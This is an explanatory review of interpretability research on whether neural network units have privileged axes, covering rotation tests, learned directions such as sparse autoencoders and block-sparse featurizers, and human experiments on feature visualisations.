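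To compare two networks, Khosla and Williams show both the same images and calculate the correlation rᵢⱼ between the responses of neuron i in one network and neuron j in the other. If the networks have equally many neurons, they pair them off so that the average correlation is as high as possible. For networks of different sizes, a neuron can divide itself among several partners. The score is

s = max Σ Pᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ,

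where Pᵢⱼ is the share of the match between neurons i and j. The shares for each neuron in the first network add up to 1/N₁, and those for each neuron in the second add up to 1/N₂, where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of neurons.

These limits prevent a large network from matching everything. Suppose network Z contains a copy of every neuron in two unrelated networks, X and Y, which have three neurons each. If we matched each neuron in X to its best partner in Z, the score would be a perfect 1. Soft matching gives 0.5, because half of Z's neurons have no counterpart in X.

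A rotation lowers the score if the two networks share axes. For example, if each network has one neuron for cats and one for cars, with responses that vary equally and independently, the neurons match perfectly and the score is 1. If we rotate the first network by 45 degrees, each of its new axes is an equal mixture of cats and cars, possibly with one sign reversed. Each new axis has a correlation of 0.71 with its partner, so the score falls to 0.71. If the networks shared no axes, a random rotation would make no difference on average.

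Khosla and Williams tested early and late layers of convolutional networks trained to classify small photographs. They compared networks that differed in starting weights, in architecture (ResNet20 and VGG16) or in training set (CIFAR10 and CIFAR100). In every comparison, the score fell as they rotated one network further. This is good evidence that convolutional networks share axes to some degree. It doesn't show what the axes mean, and Khosla and Williams add that most hidden units don't seem to have a meaning people would recognise.

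The effect of a rotation is directly visible in the first layer, where each channel's weights form a small picture. Among image patches with the same total strength, a copy of this picture excites the channel most, so the weights already serve as a feature visualisation. AlexNet's 64 first-layer filters, each 11 × 11 pixels, include many clear edge detectors. After Khosla and Williams applied a random rotation to the filters, hardly any sign of edges remained. At least in this layer, visualising random directions instead of channels would therefore miss what many of the channels detect.

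### Special axes without a unique set

In Network Dissection, the rotation came after the ReLU, so the retrained layers could undo it. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested rotating a layer's values before the nonlinearity. They took a small convolutional network with 92 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, rotated one layer, froze it and retrained all the later ones. They then repeated this for each following layer in turn.

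Accuracy remained substantially lower even after retraining, and the drop was about as large as when the frozen layers had random weights. It was larger for later layers than for early ones. The drop in accuracy agrees with the theory, since rotating before the nonlinearity changes which information the network discards. It also shows that the axes matter to the network's performance, which Network Dissection couldn't establish.

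But the same study found little evidence that training leads to one particular set of axes. Brown and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starts, paired neurons across the two networks and measured how well they matched. The match was far from perfect even in networks 32 times as wide as the standard ResNet20, and it hardly improved with width. In all but the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones.

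These results are compatible with those of Khosla and Williams, because two networks can share axes more than chance would predict and still differ on most of them. Khosla and Williams asked whether networks match better on their own axes than on randomly rotated ones. Brown and colleagues asked how close the match comes to perfect and how it compares with the match between untrained networks.

Part of the difference between networks may arise in their early layers. Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of one network into another, froze them and trained the remaining layers from a new random start. The later neurons of the two networks then matched much better, both in a convolutional network and in a vision transformer. Networks whose early axes differ may therefore develop different later axes, even when trained on the same task.

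Srivastava, Williams and colleagues tried to test directly whether some axes work better than others in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (2025). They trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10 and rewarded them for either matching or not matching a reference network, one layer at a time. The matching networks classified images more accurately at every layer, and the advantage was larger in deeper layers. This fits the idea that nonlinearities make some axes more useful. But the soft-matching score used to measure the match also depends on the geometry of the activations, so a network could lower its score by learning a worse geometry as well as by changing its axes. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the axes.

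### Networks and brains

Neuroscientists face the same question about the brain. Many of their common methods compare only the geometry of activity and ignore which neuron or region does what. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2025; full study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026), Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues applied axis-sensitive tests to brain recordings and to networks trained on natural images or sounds. They found that axes were consistent across people, and across artificial networks with different architectures and training goals. Brain systems and networks trained on the same sense also shared axes.

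The agreement with brains makes it less likely that the shared axes are a quirk of how people build artificial networks. Khosla and colleagues also report that with these axes, fewer neurons need to be active and later stages need less wiring. But brain scans measure the combined activity of the many neurons in each voxel, a small block of tissue, so a match between an artificial neuron and a voxel is weaker evidence about single cells.

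### Partially canonical axes in language models

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, extended these tests to 12 language models from six families. They also looked for the best possible axes, which gives the results for a network's own axes an upper limit as well as a lower one. They worked with the models' residual streams.

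The researchers gave the models 627 sentences and matched each unit in one model with the unit in another whose responses correlated most strongly with its own, positively or negatively. They chose the matches on one set of sentences and measured the correlations on another. Several units could share a match, so this score favours larger models, a bias that soft matching is designed to avoid. But rotation doesn't change a model's size, so comparing rotated and unrotated axes is still fair.

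The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes, which de Varda and colleagues call native, and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The difference was small, but it appeared in all 12 pairs of models, and the correlation fell as the rotation increased. Two models that differed only in their random starting weights and training order had a higher correlation, 0.30, and rotation lowered it by about as much.

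A random rotation lowers the score so little partly because the score uses the best match among hundreds or thousands of axes. Units within a model may also vary together, so many different mixtures of them would give similar responses. Random directions also give most of a correlation of 0.27, though that figure may sound like a moderate match between individual units.

To estimate the upper limit, de Varda and colleagues used gradient descent to search for the rotation that gave the best match, then tested it on new sentences. The best rotation beat the native axes in every model and every comparison. The gap was large when they compared models with each other or with features of language, and smaller when they compared models with brain scans of people reading the same sentences. The table gives the average correlations with all voxels in the brain's language areas.

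| Brain experiment | Random rotation | Native axes | Best rotation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 sentences | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.057 |
| 243 sentences | 0.036 | 0.047 | 0.067 |

All these correlations are low, partly because the scans are noisy. In both experiments, the native axes are only about a third of the way from random rotations to the best one. De Varda and colleagues call such axes partially canonical, meaning they are neither arbitrary nor the best available.

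They also compared single axes with features of language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or a word is pleasant. Native axes again matched these features better than random ones on average. A rotation chosen for all the features together did about as well as rotations chosen for each task separately, so one set of axes can suit all of them. But the comparison involved only 23 labels and ratings. A rotation can do well by lining up just a few of the model's axes with them, so we learn little about whether the other axes improve too.

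The difference between native and random axes mostly develops during training. De Varda and colleagues followed five sizes of a model called Pythia, comparing two versions of each size at 29 points in training. The difference in correlation averaged 0.003 at the start, too small to distinguish from zero, and grew to 0.014 by the end, with most of the growth coming late.

In the larger Pythia models, the correlation on the native axes rose early in training, then fell and only partly recovered. The correlation after a random rotation did the same, while the difference between the two slowly grew. So two networks can come to match less well without their axes becoming more arbitrary. The same may be true of the image networks that Brown and colleagues studied, where trained pairs matched less well than untrained ones.

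### Privileged but polysemantic

Rotation tests only compare an axis with random directions, so an axis can pass and still respond to several unrelated things. Suppose a layer has 400 neurons and stores 400 independent features that vary equally. One neuron computes (cat + car)/√2, another computes (cat − car)/√2, and the other neurons combine the remaining features in pairs in the same way. The table shows how strongly the best axis of each kind correlates with the cat feature.

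| Axes | Best correlation with "cat" |
|---|---|
| Random rotation | about 0.16 |
| The network's own neurons | 0.71 |
| Best rotation | 1.00 |

The neurons are far better than random directions because each neuron mixes only two features, while a random direction mixes hundreds. They are still polysemantic, so a picture for the first neuron would contain both cats and cars. A 45-degree rotation in the plane of the two neurons would separate the features completely. With superposition, no rotation could separate all the features, but the network's own neurons could still be much better than random directions.

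A clear drop after rotation therefore gives us a reason to visualise channels rather than random directions. It doesn't guarantee that each channel's picture will show one concept, and it leaves open whether better directions exist. For example, InceptionV1 has a channel that responds to both cats and cars, which is consistent with Network Dissection's findings.

Researchers disagree about how common such mixtures are. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread the classic examples of polysemantic neurons, and that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. Cammarata instead attributes the problem to flaws in the architecture, which overloaded the later layers, and to weak tools, which made the neurons there look more mixed than they were. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but Cammarata reports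 that 99 to 100 per cent are with newer architectural improvements and the same model size and training data. If this holds up, most channels in newer image networks are readable on their own, as well as being easier to interpret than random directions. The essay is informal, and Cammarata calls its main claim a working hypothesis.

### Why the residual stream is a special case

De Varda and colleagues measured a small difference in the residual stream, which has no nonlinear function acting on each entry separately, so their result doesn't estimate how special the channels of an image network are. Without such a function, it is surprising that the residual stream has special axes at all. The theorems of Yamins and Nayebi, which explain why neurons recur across networks, don't predict this result because they depend on such a function.

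De Varda and colleagues suggest that the cause may be Adam, a training method that adjusts the size of each weight's update separately and so treats the axes differently from other directions. Another possible cause is the hidden units in each transformer block, which do have their own nonlinearity and add their output to the residual stream. If a few of these units supply most of one entry's input, the entry could take on their meaning. The researchers haven't tested either explanation.

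Hidden units with their own nonlinearity should have more strongly privileged axes, and so should the channels of a convolutional network. The available comparison is consistent with this. De Varda and colleagues note that the native axes came much closer to the best rotation in the convolutional networks studied by Khosla and colleagues than in language models. They wonder whether language is responsible, because a language model has to fit many kinds of information into the same list of numbers. But the two sets of networks also differ in architecture and kind of layer, so we can't tell which difference matters.

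In vision transformers, the feed-forward units that gave Ghiasi and colleagues readable pictures each have their own nonlinearity. A researcher who visualises a single entry of the residual stream, which has no such nonlinearity, has much less reason to expect it to represent anything in particular.

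## Directions learned from data

Rotation tests compare channels with random directions, which are a weak baseline. When de Varda and colleagues searched for the best rotation, it outperformed the language models' own axes in every comparison, so directions better than a network's own units can exist. Researchers look for such directions by analysing activations, using labelled examples or training a second algorithm. Each method assumes something about how networks store concepts, and that assumption limits what the method can find.

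### From one activation vector to an atlas

The simplest direction to use is an activation vector itself. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* runs a photograph through InceptionV1 and makes an image from the activation vector at every position of a layer. These small images form a grid that covers the photograph. Each image's area reflects the length of its vector, because the direction alone doesn't show how strongly the network responded at that position.

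This method assumes very little. The network produced each of these vectors, so there is no risk of visualising a mixture that no image can activate. But a patch usually contains several concepts, and its visualisation blends them. The grid also describes only one photograph.

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* extends the idea to a whole collection of photographs:

1. Run one million random ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and record the activation vector at one random position in each, avoiding the edges.
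2. Lay out the vectors on a flat map with UMAP, an algorithm that places similar vectors close together.
3. Divide the map into a grid and average the vectors in each cell.
4. Make an image for each average, using the cosine-weighted objective.

In layer mixed4c, one side of the map runs from animal heads through fur and legs to bare ground, beaches and open water. Separate regions contain text and people. Sand and water are also separate areas in this layer, and both support the label "sandbar". In mixed5b, near the end of the network, a single area combines the two. Pictures of individual channels would not show this, because they don't show which channels tend to be active together.

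An average is only meaningful if the vectors in a cell are similar. If one patch gives (3, 1) and another gives (1, 3), their average is (2, 2), and the picture may show a blend that neither patch contains. UMAP makes this less likely by grouping similar vectors, but it preserves only some of the structure of the original space. The atlas has smooth paths, such as one from water to beach to rocky cliffs, but its makers say they don't know what such a path looks like in the original space.

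An atlas also depends on the photographs used to make it. The people in the mixed4c atlas have very uniform skin colour, and the researchers suspect this reflects the training data. If the sample contains no example of something the network can detect, the atlas will not show it.

### Components of the activations

Another group of methods looks for a small set of directions whose weighted sums can rebuild every activation vector. An invented example shows how much the result depends on the method. In a layer with two channels, concept A activates the channels in the ratio 3 to 1, and concept B in the ratio 1 to 3. Each patch contains only one concept, at strength 1 or 2. The four possible activation vectors are (3, 1), (6, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 6), so both channels are polysemantic.

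| Method | What it looks for | Directions it finds here |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Directions at right angles along which the activations vary most | (1, −1) and (1, 1) |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | Directions without negative weights, added in non-negative amounts | (3, 1) and (1, 3), or any wider pair up to the channels' own axes |
| Clustering by angle | Groups of vectors that point in similar directions | (3, 1) and (1, 3) |
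| Sparse autoencoder | Directions of which only a few are active at once | (3, 1) and (1, 3) |

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average vector, here (3, 3), then finds the direction with the most variation and, at right angles to it, the direction with the next most. The variance is 5 along (1, −1) and 2 along (1, 1), so these are the first and second components. The first contrasts the two concepts, so its picture would show A with every trace of B suppressed, and the picture for the opposite direction would show B. The second gives A and B the same score, so its picture could show either or a mixture. PCA can't return both concepts' directions, because they are 53 degrees apart and its components have to be at right angles.

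Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) has no such rule, but several answers can fit equally well. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses it to simplify the response to a single photograph. For a layer with 14 × 14 positions and 512 channels, the method arranges the activations in a table H with 196 rows and 512 columns and approximates it as

H ≈ SV,

where no entry of S or V is negative. With six groups, each of the six rows of V is a direction to visualise, and each column of S is a map of where that direction is active. The two smaller tables hold 4,248 numbers instead of 100,352. In the researchers' experience, the groups seem more independent and meaningful than those from methods that allow negative numbers, although they describe the activations less efficiently. The groups fit one photograph only, and a new photograph needs a new set. They help to explain a particular response,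 but they aren't lasting units of the network.

In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) tested such methods where they knew the right answer. They built 28 striped filters that differed in stripe width, angle and phase (where the light and dark stripes fall). They checked whether each method found directions along which one of these properties changed. For each direction, they made a row of pictures running from the lowest value in the data to the highest.

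PCA found width and phase but missed angle. NMF found none of the three, possibly because its directions can't take negative values. Independent component analysis (ICA) found all three. It looks for directions whose scores vary independently, and these don't have to be at right angles.

Dey and colleagues then tried PCA and ICA on the first two layers of InceptionV1. They expected to find seven properties in each layer, such as stripe angle and the contrast between orange and blue. ICA found all seven in both layers, while PCA missed two in the first layer and one in the second. This is weaker evidence than the filter test, because the researchers judged the pictures themselves and took their expectations from an earlier catalogue of the layers' channels. The test shows that ICA can recover properties people had already found by studying channels.

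One argument against relying on channels alone is that a channel's picture shows only that channel's preferred pattern, such as stripes at 30 degrees. A row of pictures along a direction can show that a whole group of channels responds to the same property, the angle of the stripes, and that the channels differ only in which angle they prefer.

### Clusters, and pairs of channels that work better together

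Clustering assumes that activation vectors fall into groups. In k-means clustering, a researcher chooses the number of groups, K, and K starting vectors. The algorithm assigns each activation vector to the nearest starting vector, replaces each starting vector with the average of its group, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Each final average is a direction. If many patches in the two-channel example contained both concepts, they would form their own cluster near (1, 1), and the combination would appear as a third concept.

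Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, compared k-means with several alternatives in an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10. The layer has 256 channels, which they call neurons, and they averaged each channel's activation over all positions. They scored each direction by the similarity among the five photographs that activate it most. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce in a separate network.

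Directions from k-means scored higher than channels and higher than directions from PCA, ICA, NMF and a small sparse autoencoder. In a second test, a program was given example photographs and had to tell which of two new ones activated a direction more strongly. It did better with k-means directions than with channels, even when all the photographs came from the middle of the activation range.

The similarity score, LPIPS, may favour clustering, though. K-means groups photographs that produce similar activation vectors, and LPIPS rates photographs as similar if they produce similar activations in another network. If the two networks have similar early layers, photographs from one cluster will score well almost automatically. Klindt and colleagues found that clusters also scored higher than channels in untrained networks, so part of the advantage comes from the photographs and the architecture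 rather than from concepts the network has learned.

The measure has been only partly checked against human judgements. It agreed with them moderately well in early layers, reaching 0.71 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the main comparison uses an early layer. Clusters may not have the same advantage in later layers, where channels respond to objects and their parts.

Klindt and colleagues also looked for pairs of channels that are clearer together than apart. For channels a and b, they calculated

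synergy(a, b) = I(a + b) − max[I(a), I(b)],

where I is the similarity score and a + b is the sum of the two channels' activations, after putting them on the same scale. Most pairs had negative synergy, so adding two channels usually made the top photographs less alike. But a good fraction of pairs improved, and channels with low scores could gain the most. A combination can therefore be more interpretable than either of its parts, as we would expect if the network spreads some features over several channels. The best examples need some caution, because 256 channels form 32,640 pairs and each score depends on only five photographs. Some pairs will look good by luck.

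### Reading a concept and writing it

With labelled photographs, a researcher can find a direction for a particular concept, such as dogs. The usual method is to collect activation vectors from patches with and without the concept, then train a linear classifier to separate them. The classifier's weights are the direction. This method only finds directions for concepts that someone has labelled, and it returns a direction for any set of labels, whether or not the network uses the concept.

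The classifier's direction is good for detecting dogs, but it may not be the direction in which a dog changes the activations. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, give each concept two directions for this reason. They describe an activation vector as

x = αs + βd,

where s is the direction in which the network writes the concept, α is how strongly the concept is present, and βd is everything else. To read α, we need a direction w with w · s = 1 and w · d = 0. The dot product w · x is then exactly α.

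Suppose a dog activates only channel 1, so s = (1, 0), while grass activates both channels equally, so d = (1, 1). The reading direction is w = (1, −1). Although dogs don't affect channel 2, its weight is negative because subtracting channel 2 cancels out the grass.

| Patch | Activation vector | Score on the reading direction (1, −1) | Score on the writing direction (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (α = 2) | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
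| Grass (β = 3) | (3, 3) | 0 | 3 |
| Dog on grass | (5, 3) | 2 | 5 |

The two directions would give different pictures. With the reading direction, grass adds nothing to the score, so an optimised image would show a dog without grass. It might also contain unrelated patterns that push channel 2 down. With the writing direction and a plain dot product, grass raises the score as much as a dog does, so the picture could show both. Cosine weighting lowers the score for grass because grass doesn't point in the direction (1, 0). With n = 4, the score for grass alone falls from 3 to 0.75, while the dog's score stays at 2.

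The directions for reading and writing a concept are the same if the concept's direction is at right angles to those of all other concepts. They differ more as concepts overlap more, so the distinction matters most in layers with a lot of superposition.

The distinction also matters when a researcher edits activations to see how the network's output changes. Adding (1, −1) to an activation vector adds two units of dog and removes one unit of grass, while adding (1, 0) changes only the amount of dog.

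We can estimate the writing direction once we have the reading direction. If z = w · x is the reading for each patch, then

s ≈ cov(x, z) / var(z),

which measures how much each channel changes when the reading goes up by one. The estimate goes wrong for concepts that exclude each other. A patch that shows a car rarely shows a tree, so the formula would give the car's direction a negative amount of tree. Doumanoglou and colleagues avoid this by using only patches that contain the concept.

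The full method needs no labels. It learns reading directions by clustering and estimates the writing directions at the same time. It also uses the network's later layers, shifting the activation vectors until every concept detector's output is uncertain and adjusting the directions so that the network's prediction becomes uncertain too. This favours concepts that affect the prediction.

In a test with three artificial concepts in an eight-dimensional space, the method recovered both directions of every concept almost perfectly. The researchers generated the data from the equations the method assumes, so the test shows only that the method works when those equations hold. They report that in real vision networks it often scored much better than PCA and NMF on interpretability measures.

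### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns a reading and a writing direction for each of its features. It turns an activation vector x into a long list of feature activations f and then rebuilds x from them:

f = ReLU(Ex + b), x′ = Df + c.

Each row of E is a reading direction, each column of D is a writing direction, and b and c are lists of constants. Training makes x′ as close to x as possible while keeping most entries of f at zero, either by penalising the sum of the entries or by allowing only a fixed number to be nonzero. The list f is usually much longer than x, so the autoencoder can represent more features than the layer has dimensions. This relies on the assumptions that each concept corresponds to one direction and that only a few concepts are present at a time.

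To visualise a feature, a researcher can maximise either its entry in f or the dot product with its writing direction. For images, the optimisation loop works as usual. Text is harder to optimise because it consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), which can't change by small amounts.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, developed a method for text and tested it on sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google:

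1. Start from single tokens and extend them with tokens that the language model considers likely, at the end or in the middle. Keep the texts that activate the feature most, in several separate groups.
2. Replace tokens in these texts. Choose some replacements with the help of the gradient, which gives a rough estimate of what each swap would do, and others from the language model's own predictions.
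3. Keep the best texts in every group, so that one early success doesn't crowd out the rest, and repeat step 2.

Cardoso and colleagues compared ADAPT with three earlier methods on 486 features from six layers. ADAPT reached a higher activation than the gradient-based method GCG on 70.4 per cent of features, and beat the other two on 78.6 and 84.0 per cent. The search is difficult because a feature may respond to only one token in the vocabulary. The gradient was a poor guide to which token swaps would raise the activation, although its top suggestions included some unusually good ones.

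Without regularisation, an image optimised for a channel tends to become noise. Text optimised with GCG is also gibberish, but it was usually easy to interpret when it activated a feature more strongly than any example from the dataset. Penalising unnatural text didn't make the results noticeably clearer to three raters, one of whom was an author of the study. All the features came from a sparse autoencoder, so these results don't show whether text optimised for individual neurons would be any less clear.

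ADAPT can also combine features. Given a feature that responds to Marvel films and another that responds to magnets, it produced text containing "Stark magnet", after the Marvel character Tony Stark. As with pairs of image channels, some pairs of features couldn't be active together.

### What a sparse autoencoder can impose

A sparse autoencoder can produce features with readable pictures without finding the concepts the network uses, because its training rewards sparsity and the sparsest description is sometimes a different one. Suppose a network stores "red" and "ball" as two directions at right angles, and a photograph of a red ball activates both at strength 1. An autoencoder with a separate feature for each has activations that add up to 2. If it instead has a single "red ball" feature, with a direction halfway between the two, the activation is only 1.41. Training penalises the sum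 of the activations, so when red balls are common it favours the "red ball" feature, even if the network always handles colour and shape separately, and a stronger penalty increases this preference.

The number of features matters too. Suppose a network represents a curve's orientation as a point on a circle, and all orientations are equally common. An autoencoder with N evenly spaced directions, one active at a time, must divide the circle into N slices.

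| Number of directions | Orientations that each covers | Average share of squared length lost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 18% |
| 8 | 45° | 5.0% |
| 16 | 22.5° | 1.3% |
| 32 | 11.25° | 0.3% |

Every row gives readable pictures, such as curves that open towards the upper left, but no row has the correct number of concepts. Adding directions always reduces the reconstruction error, so we can't use the error to decide how many to learn. We can also rotate all N directions by the same angle without changing the error. Two autoencoders that start from different random weights could therefore learn different slices and fit equally well. A researcher who visualised one of them would see a neat set of curve detectors, but their exact orientations would depend on the random starting weights.

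In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) list several such problems as reasons to prefer neurons. One is splitting, in which several narrow features replace a broad one. Another is absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate in cases that a more specific feature covers. An autoencoder also never rebuilds the activations exactly, and the remaining error has no interpretation. If the error contains something the network uses, no picture of a feature will show it.

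### Concepts with more than one dimension

The slices disappear if a single unit can have several dimensions. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) proposes block-sparse featurizers, autoencoders whose directions come in groups called blocks. Only a few blocks are active at once, but an active block can use all its directions freely. In the circle example, one block with two directions represents every orientation exactly.

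The main test case for directions learned from data is the curve detectors in InceptionV1, which are among the best-known channels in the field. Each channel responds to a range of orientations, and together the ranges are spread around the full circle, with gaps between them. Fel and colleagues recount that Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1 in 2024 and found features that fill most of these gaps. Someone who visualised only the channels would therefore have missed some curve orientations.

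Fel and colleagues argue that the channels and the autoencoder's features each capture part of one continuous concept. They trained a featurizer with 16 directions per block, and a single block responded to curves of every orientation. When they rotated an artificial curve through a full turn, the block's contribution traced a closed loop. They split this loop into waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per turn. The first three waves made up 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variation.

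The wave that repeats twice has the same value for a curve and for that curve rotated 180 degrees. This could explain why some channels in InceptionV1 respond equally to both. If so, such a channel represents one part of a single concept rather than a mix of two unrelated things.

A block has no single best image because its strength is the length of a vector with several coordinates, and rotating the vector leaves its length unchanged, as with the layer objective. Maximising the length would push the image towards whichever part of the concept it already resembled. Fel and colleagues instead choose a series of points inside a block and make an image for each. For one block in DINOv3, a vision transformer, the images change smoothly from leafy cabbage to cauliflower florets. Visualising one direction in that block would have shown only one point in this range.

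Fel and colleagues tested how many dimensions concepts need by giving blocks (groups of directions) in DINOv3 up to 16 directions each and measuring how many they used. The average levelled off at about three. The researchers also calculated how many bits it takes to describe an activation vector, including which units are active. Blocks save bits because one label covers several directions. Naming 4 active directions out of 16 takes about 10.8 bits, but if the 16 are grouped into 4 equal blocks, naming 1 active block takes 2. Blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions, shorter than those from an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

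Block methods also make assumptions, and a short description does not prove that a concept is real. The bit count favours grouping directions that tend to be active together, whether or not the network treats them as one thing. In a test with artificial data, block methods recovered 93 to 97 per cent of the variation in each concept, against about 53 per cent for a sparse autoencoder. But the data were sums of low-dimensional shapes, which is the structure block methods assume.

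A check on lighting is more independent, because the researchers knew the actual brightness without relying on the featurizer or the network. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve three-dimensional models while moving a simulated sun, and the strength of one block in DINOv3 followed the brightness.

### The recent case for neurons

Many comparisons between learned directions and neurons in language models may have used the wrong neurons. Each feed-forward layer of a transformer computes hidden activations, applies a nonlinear function to each one, and then mixes the results linearly into an output. According to Arora and colleagues, earlier work compared sparse autoencoders with the entries of the output. Those entries, like the entries of the residual stream, have no nonlinearity of their own to distinguish them from other directions.

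Arora and colleagues used the hidden activations instead. They worked with Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, and looked for circuits, meaning small sets of units that account for a particular behaviour. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "the parents". To test a circuit, they replaced the activation of every unit outside it with that unit's average and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained:

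faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (whole model − nothing),

where "nothing" is the preference when all units are at their averages. If the whole model prefers "are" by 5 points, a model with everything averaged by 1 point and the circuit by 4.8, the faithfulness is 3.8/4 = 0.95.

Circuits made of hidden neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of output entries. With a better method for estimating each unit's importance, about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness, and neurons did as well as sparse autoencoder features. Replacing those neurons' activations with their averages removed nearly all of the preference. In a second task, where the model had to identify a city's state and then that state's capital, small groups of neurons corresponded to individual steps.

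This result removes one argument for learned directions, at least in this kind of layer, since neurons can give an equally compact account of a behaviour. It doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning, because a neuron that matters for verb agreement may also respond to several other things that a test on verbs would not reveal. Optimising an input for that neuron could still produce a mixture of the things it responds to.

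De Varda and colleagues found a related advantage even in the residual stream. They trained linear models to read properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, from the activations of 12 language models. In all 12, the linear models' weights were concentrated on fewer entries than after a random rotation. A direction that could use many neurons can therefore depend mainly on a few.

Some polysemantic neurons may also be easier to interpret than their top activations suggest. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider et al., 2026) assigns concepts to ranges of a neuron's activation. Changing only the range for one concept damaged other concepts much less than switching off the whole neuron. Feature visualisation would miss most of these ranges because it shows only what drives the neuron to its maximum. However, ranges can't separate concepts that activate a neuron equally. In the earlier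 example of five features in two dimensions, a faint cat activated neuron 2 exactly as much as a clear car.

Cammarata argues that nearly all neurons in an image network can be readable on their own, but also co-wrote *Structuring Sparsity*, which treats curve neurons as slices of a larger concept. The two positions are compatible because a channel that responds only to curves at one angle has a clear meaning and an accurate picture, even though the picture doesn't show that the channel belongs to a family of channels that together cover every angle.

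The best unit may also depend on the part of the network. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of Goodfire, the company behind *Structuring Sparsity*, says he expects no single tool to work best everywhere. He predicts something like block-sparse units for the residual stream, and he considers feed-forward layers fairly sparse and tractable already. For attention layers, he expects researchers to break up the weights instead of the activations.

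## Experiments with human viewers

A feature visualisation is useful only if the people who look at it learn something true about the unit. Researchers often check this by looking at the pictures themselves, or they let a computer score how alike the pictures are. Since 2020, several groups have instead run controlled experiments with outside participants. Most use a version of the same task:

1. The participant sees nine reference images that strongly activate a unit on one side of the screen, and nine that activate it weakly on the other.
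2. Between them are two new photographs, one that activates the unit strongly and one that doesn't.
3. The participant chooses the photograph that belongs with the strongly activating images.

Someone who guesses will be right half the time. Accuracy above that measures the visual coherence of the strongly activating images, meaning how far they share a pattern that people can recognise in a new photograph.

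A channel can score well without having a single meaning. If its reference images show five cats and four cars, a participant can still match a new photograph of a car to the four cars. The task also doesn't measure whether a channel affects the network's output. People would easily recognise the images for a channel that responds only to blue sky, even if no later layer used that channel.

### Optimised images against photographs

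*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the task to measure how much optimised images help people. The study tested channels of InceptionV1, using images optimised to maximise a channel's average activation. In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly in 82 per cent of trials with optimised images and in 92 per cent with top-activating photographs. Without reference images, they were close to chance. They were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with optimised images.

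A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of reference images.

| Reference images | Optimised | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | about 65% | 73% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 72% | 91% |

The first experiment also used nine images of each kind, with optimised images giving 82 per cent rather than 72, so the direction of the gap is more certain than its size. The result for a single image matters because many publications show only one optimised image per unit.

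Experts did no better than lay people. Participants did only slightly better on channels that the researchers had picked for their clear pictures than on random ones, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. This partly addresses the worry that published pictures are unrepresentative, although a test on ten people could easily miss a moderate difference.

Photographs may have an advantage in this test because the two new images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. They left pictures of single neurons and of combined units to future work, so their results apply only to the channel average.

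Optimised images might still be better at showing what causes a response, since photographs also contain things that merely appear alongside the cause. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). Participants saw two copies of a strongly activating photograph, each with a grey or coloured square over a different place, and had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. Someone who knows that a channel responds to a dog's eyes should choose the copy where the eyes are visible.

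In all, 323 people took part online, with 50 in each of the five conditions of the main experiment. Accuracy was about 67 per cent with optimised images, 66 to 67 per cent with photographs or a mixture of the two, and 60 per cent with no reference images. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would have given 63 per cent. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. The square had a fixed size and often couldn't cover exactly the part that mattered, which limited how well anyone could do. Still, there was no sign that optimised images reveal causes better than photographs do.

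Later experiments mostly compared ways of making optimised images. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, 191 participants did the covering task with images from one of two methods, or with no images. In *VITAL*, 58 participants judged how well optimised images matched words and photographs, and described some of the images in their own words. Neither experiment compared channels with other directions.

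### Larger networks and automated scoring

A larger network has more channels, so it might need less superposition and have clearer channels. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) looked for this effect in nine networks. They collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 people on 767 units. With photographs as references, viewers were about 80 per cent accurate for every network, and none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest. Optimised images helped viewers less than photographs did for all nine networks.

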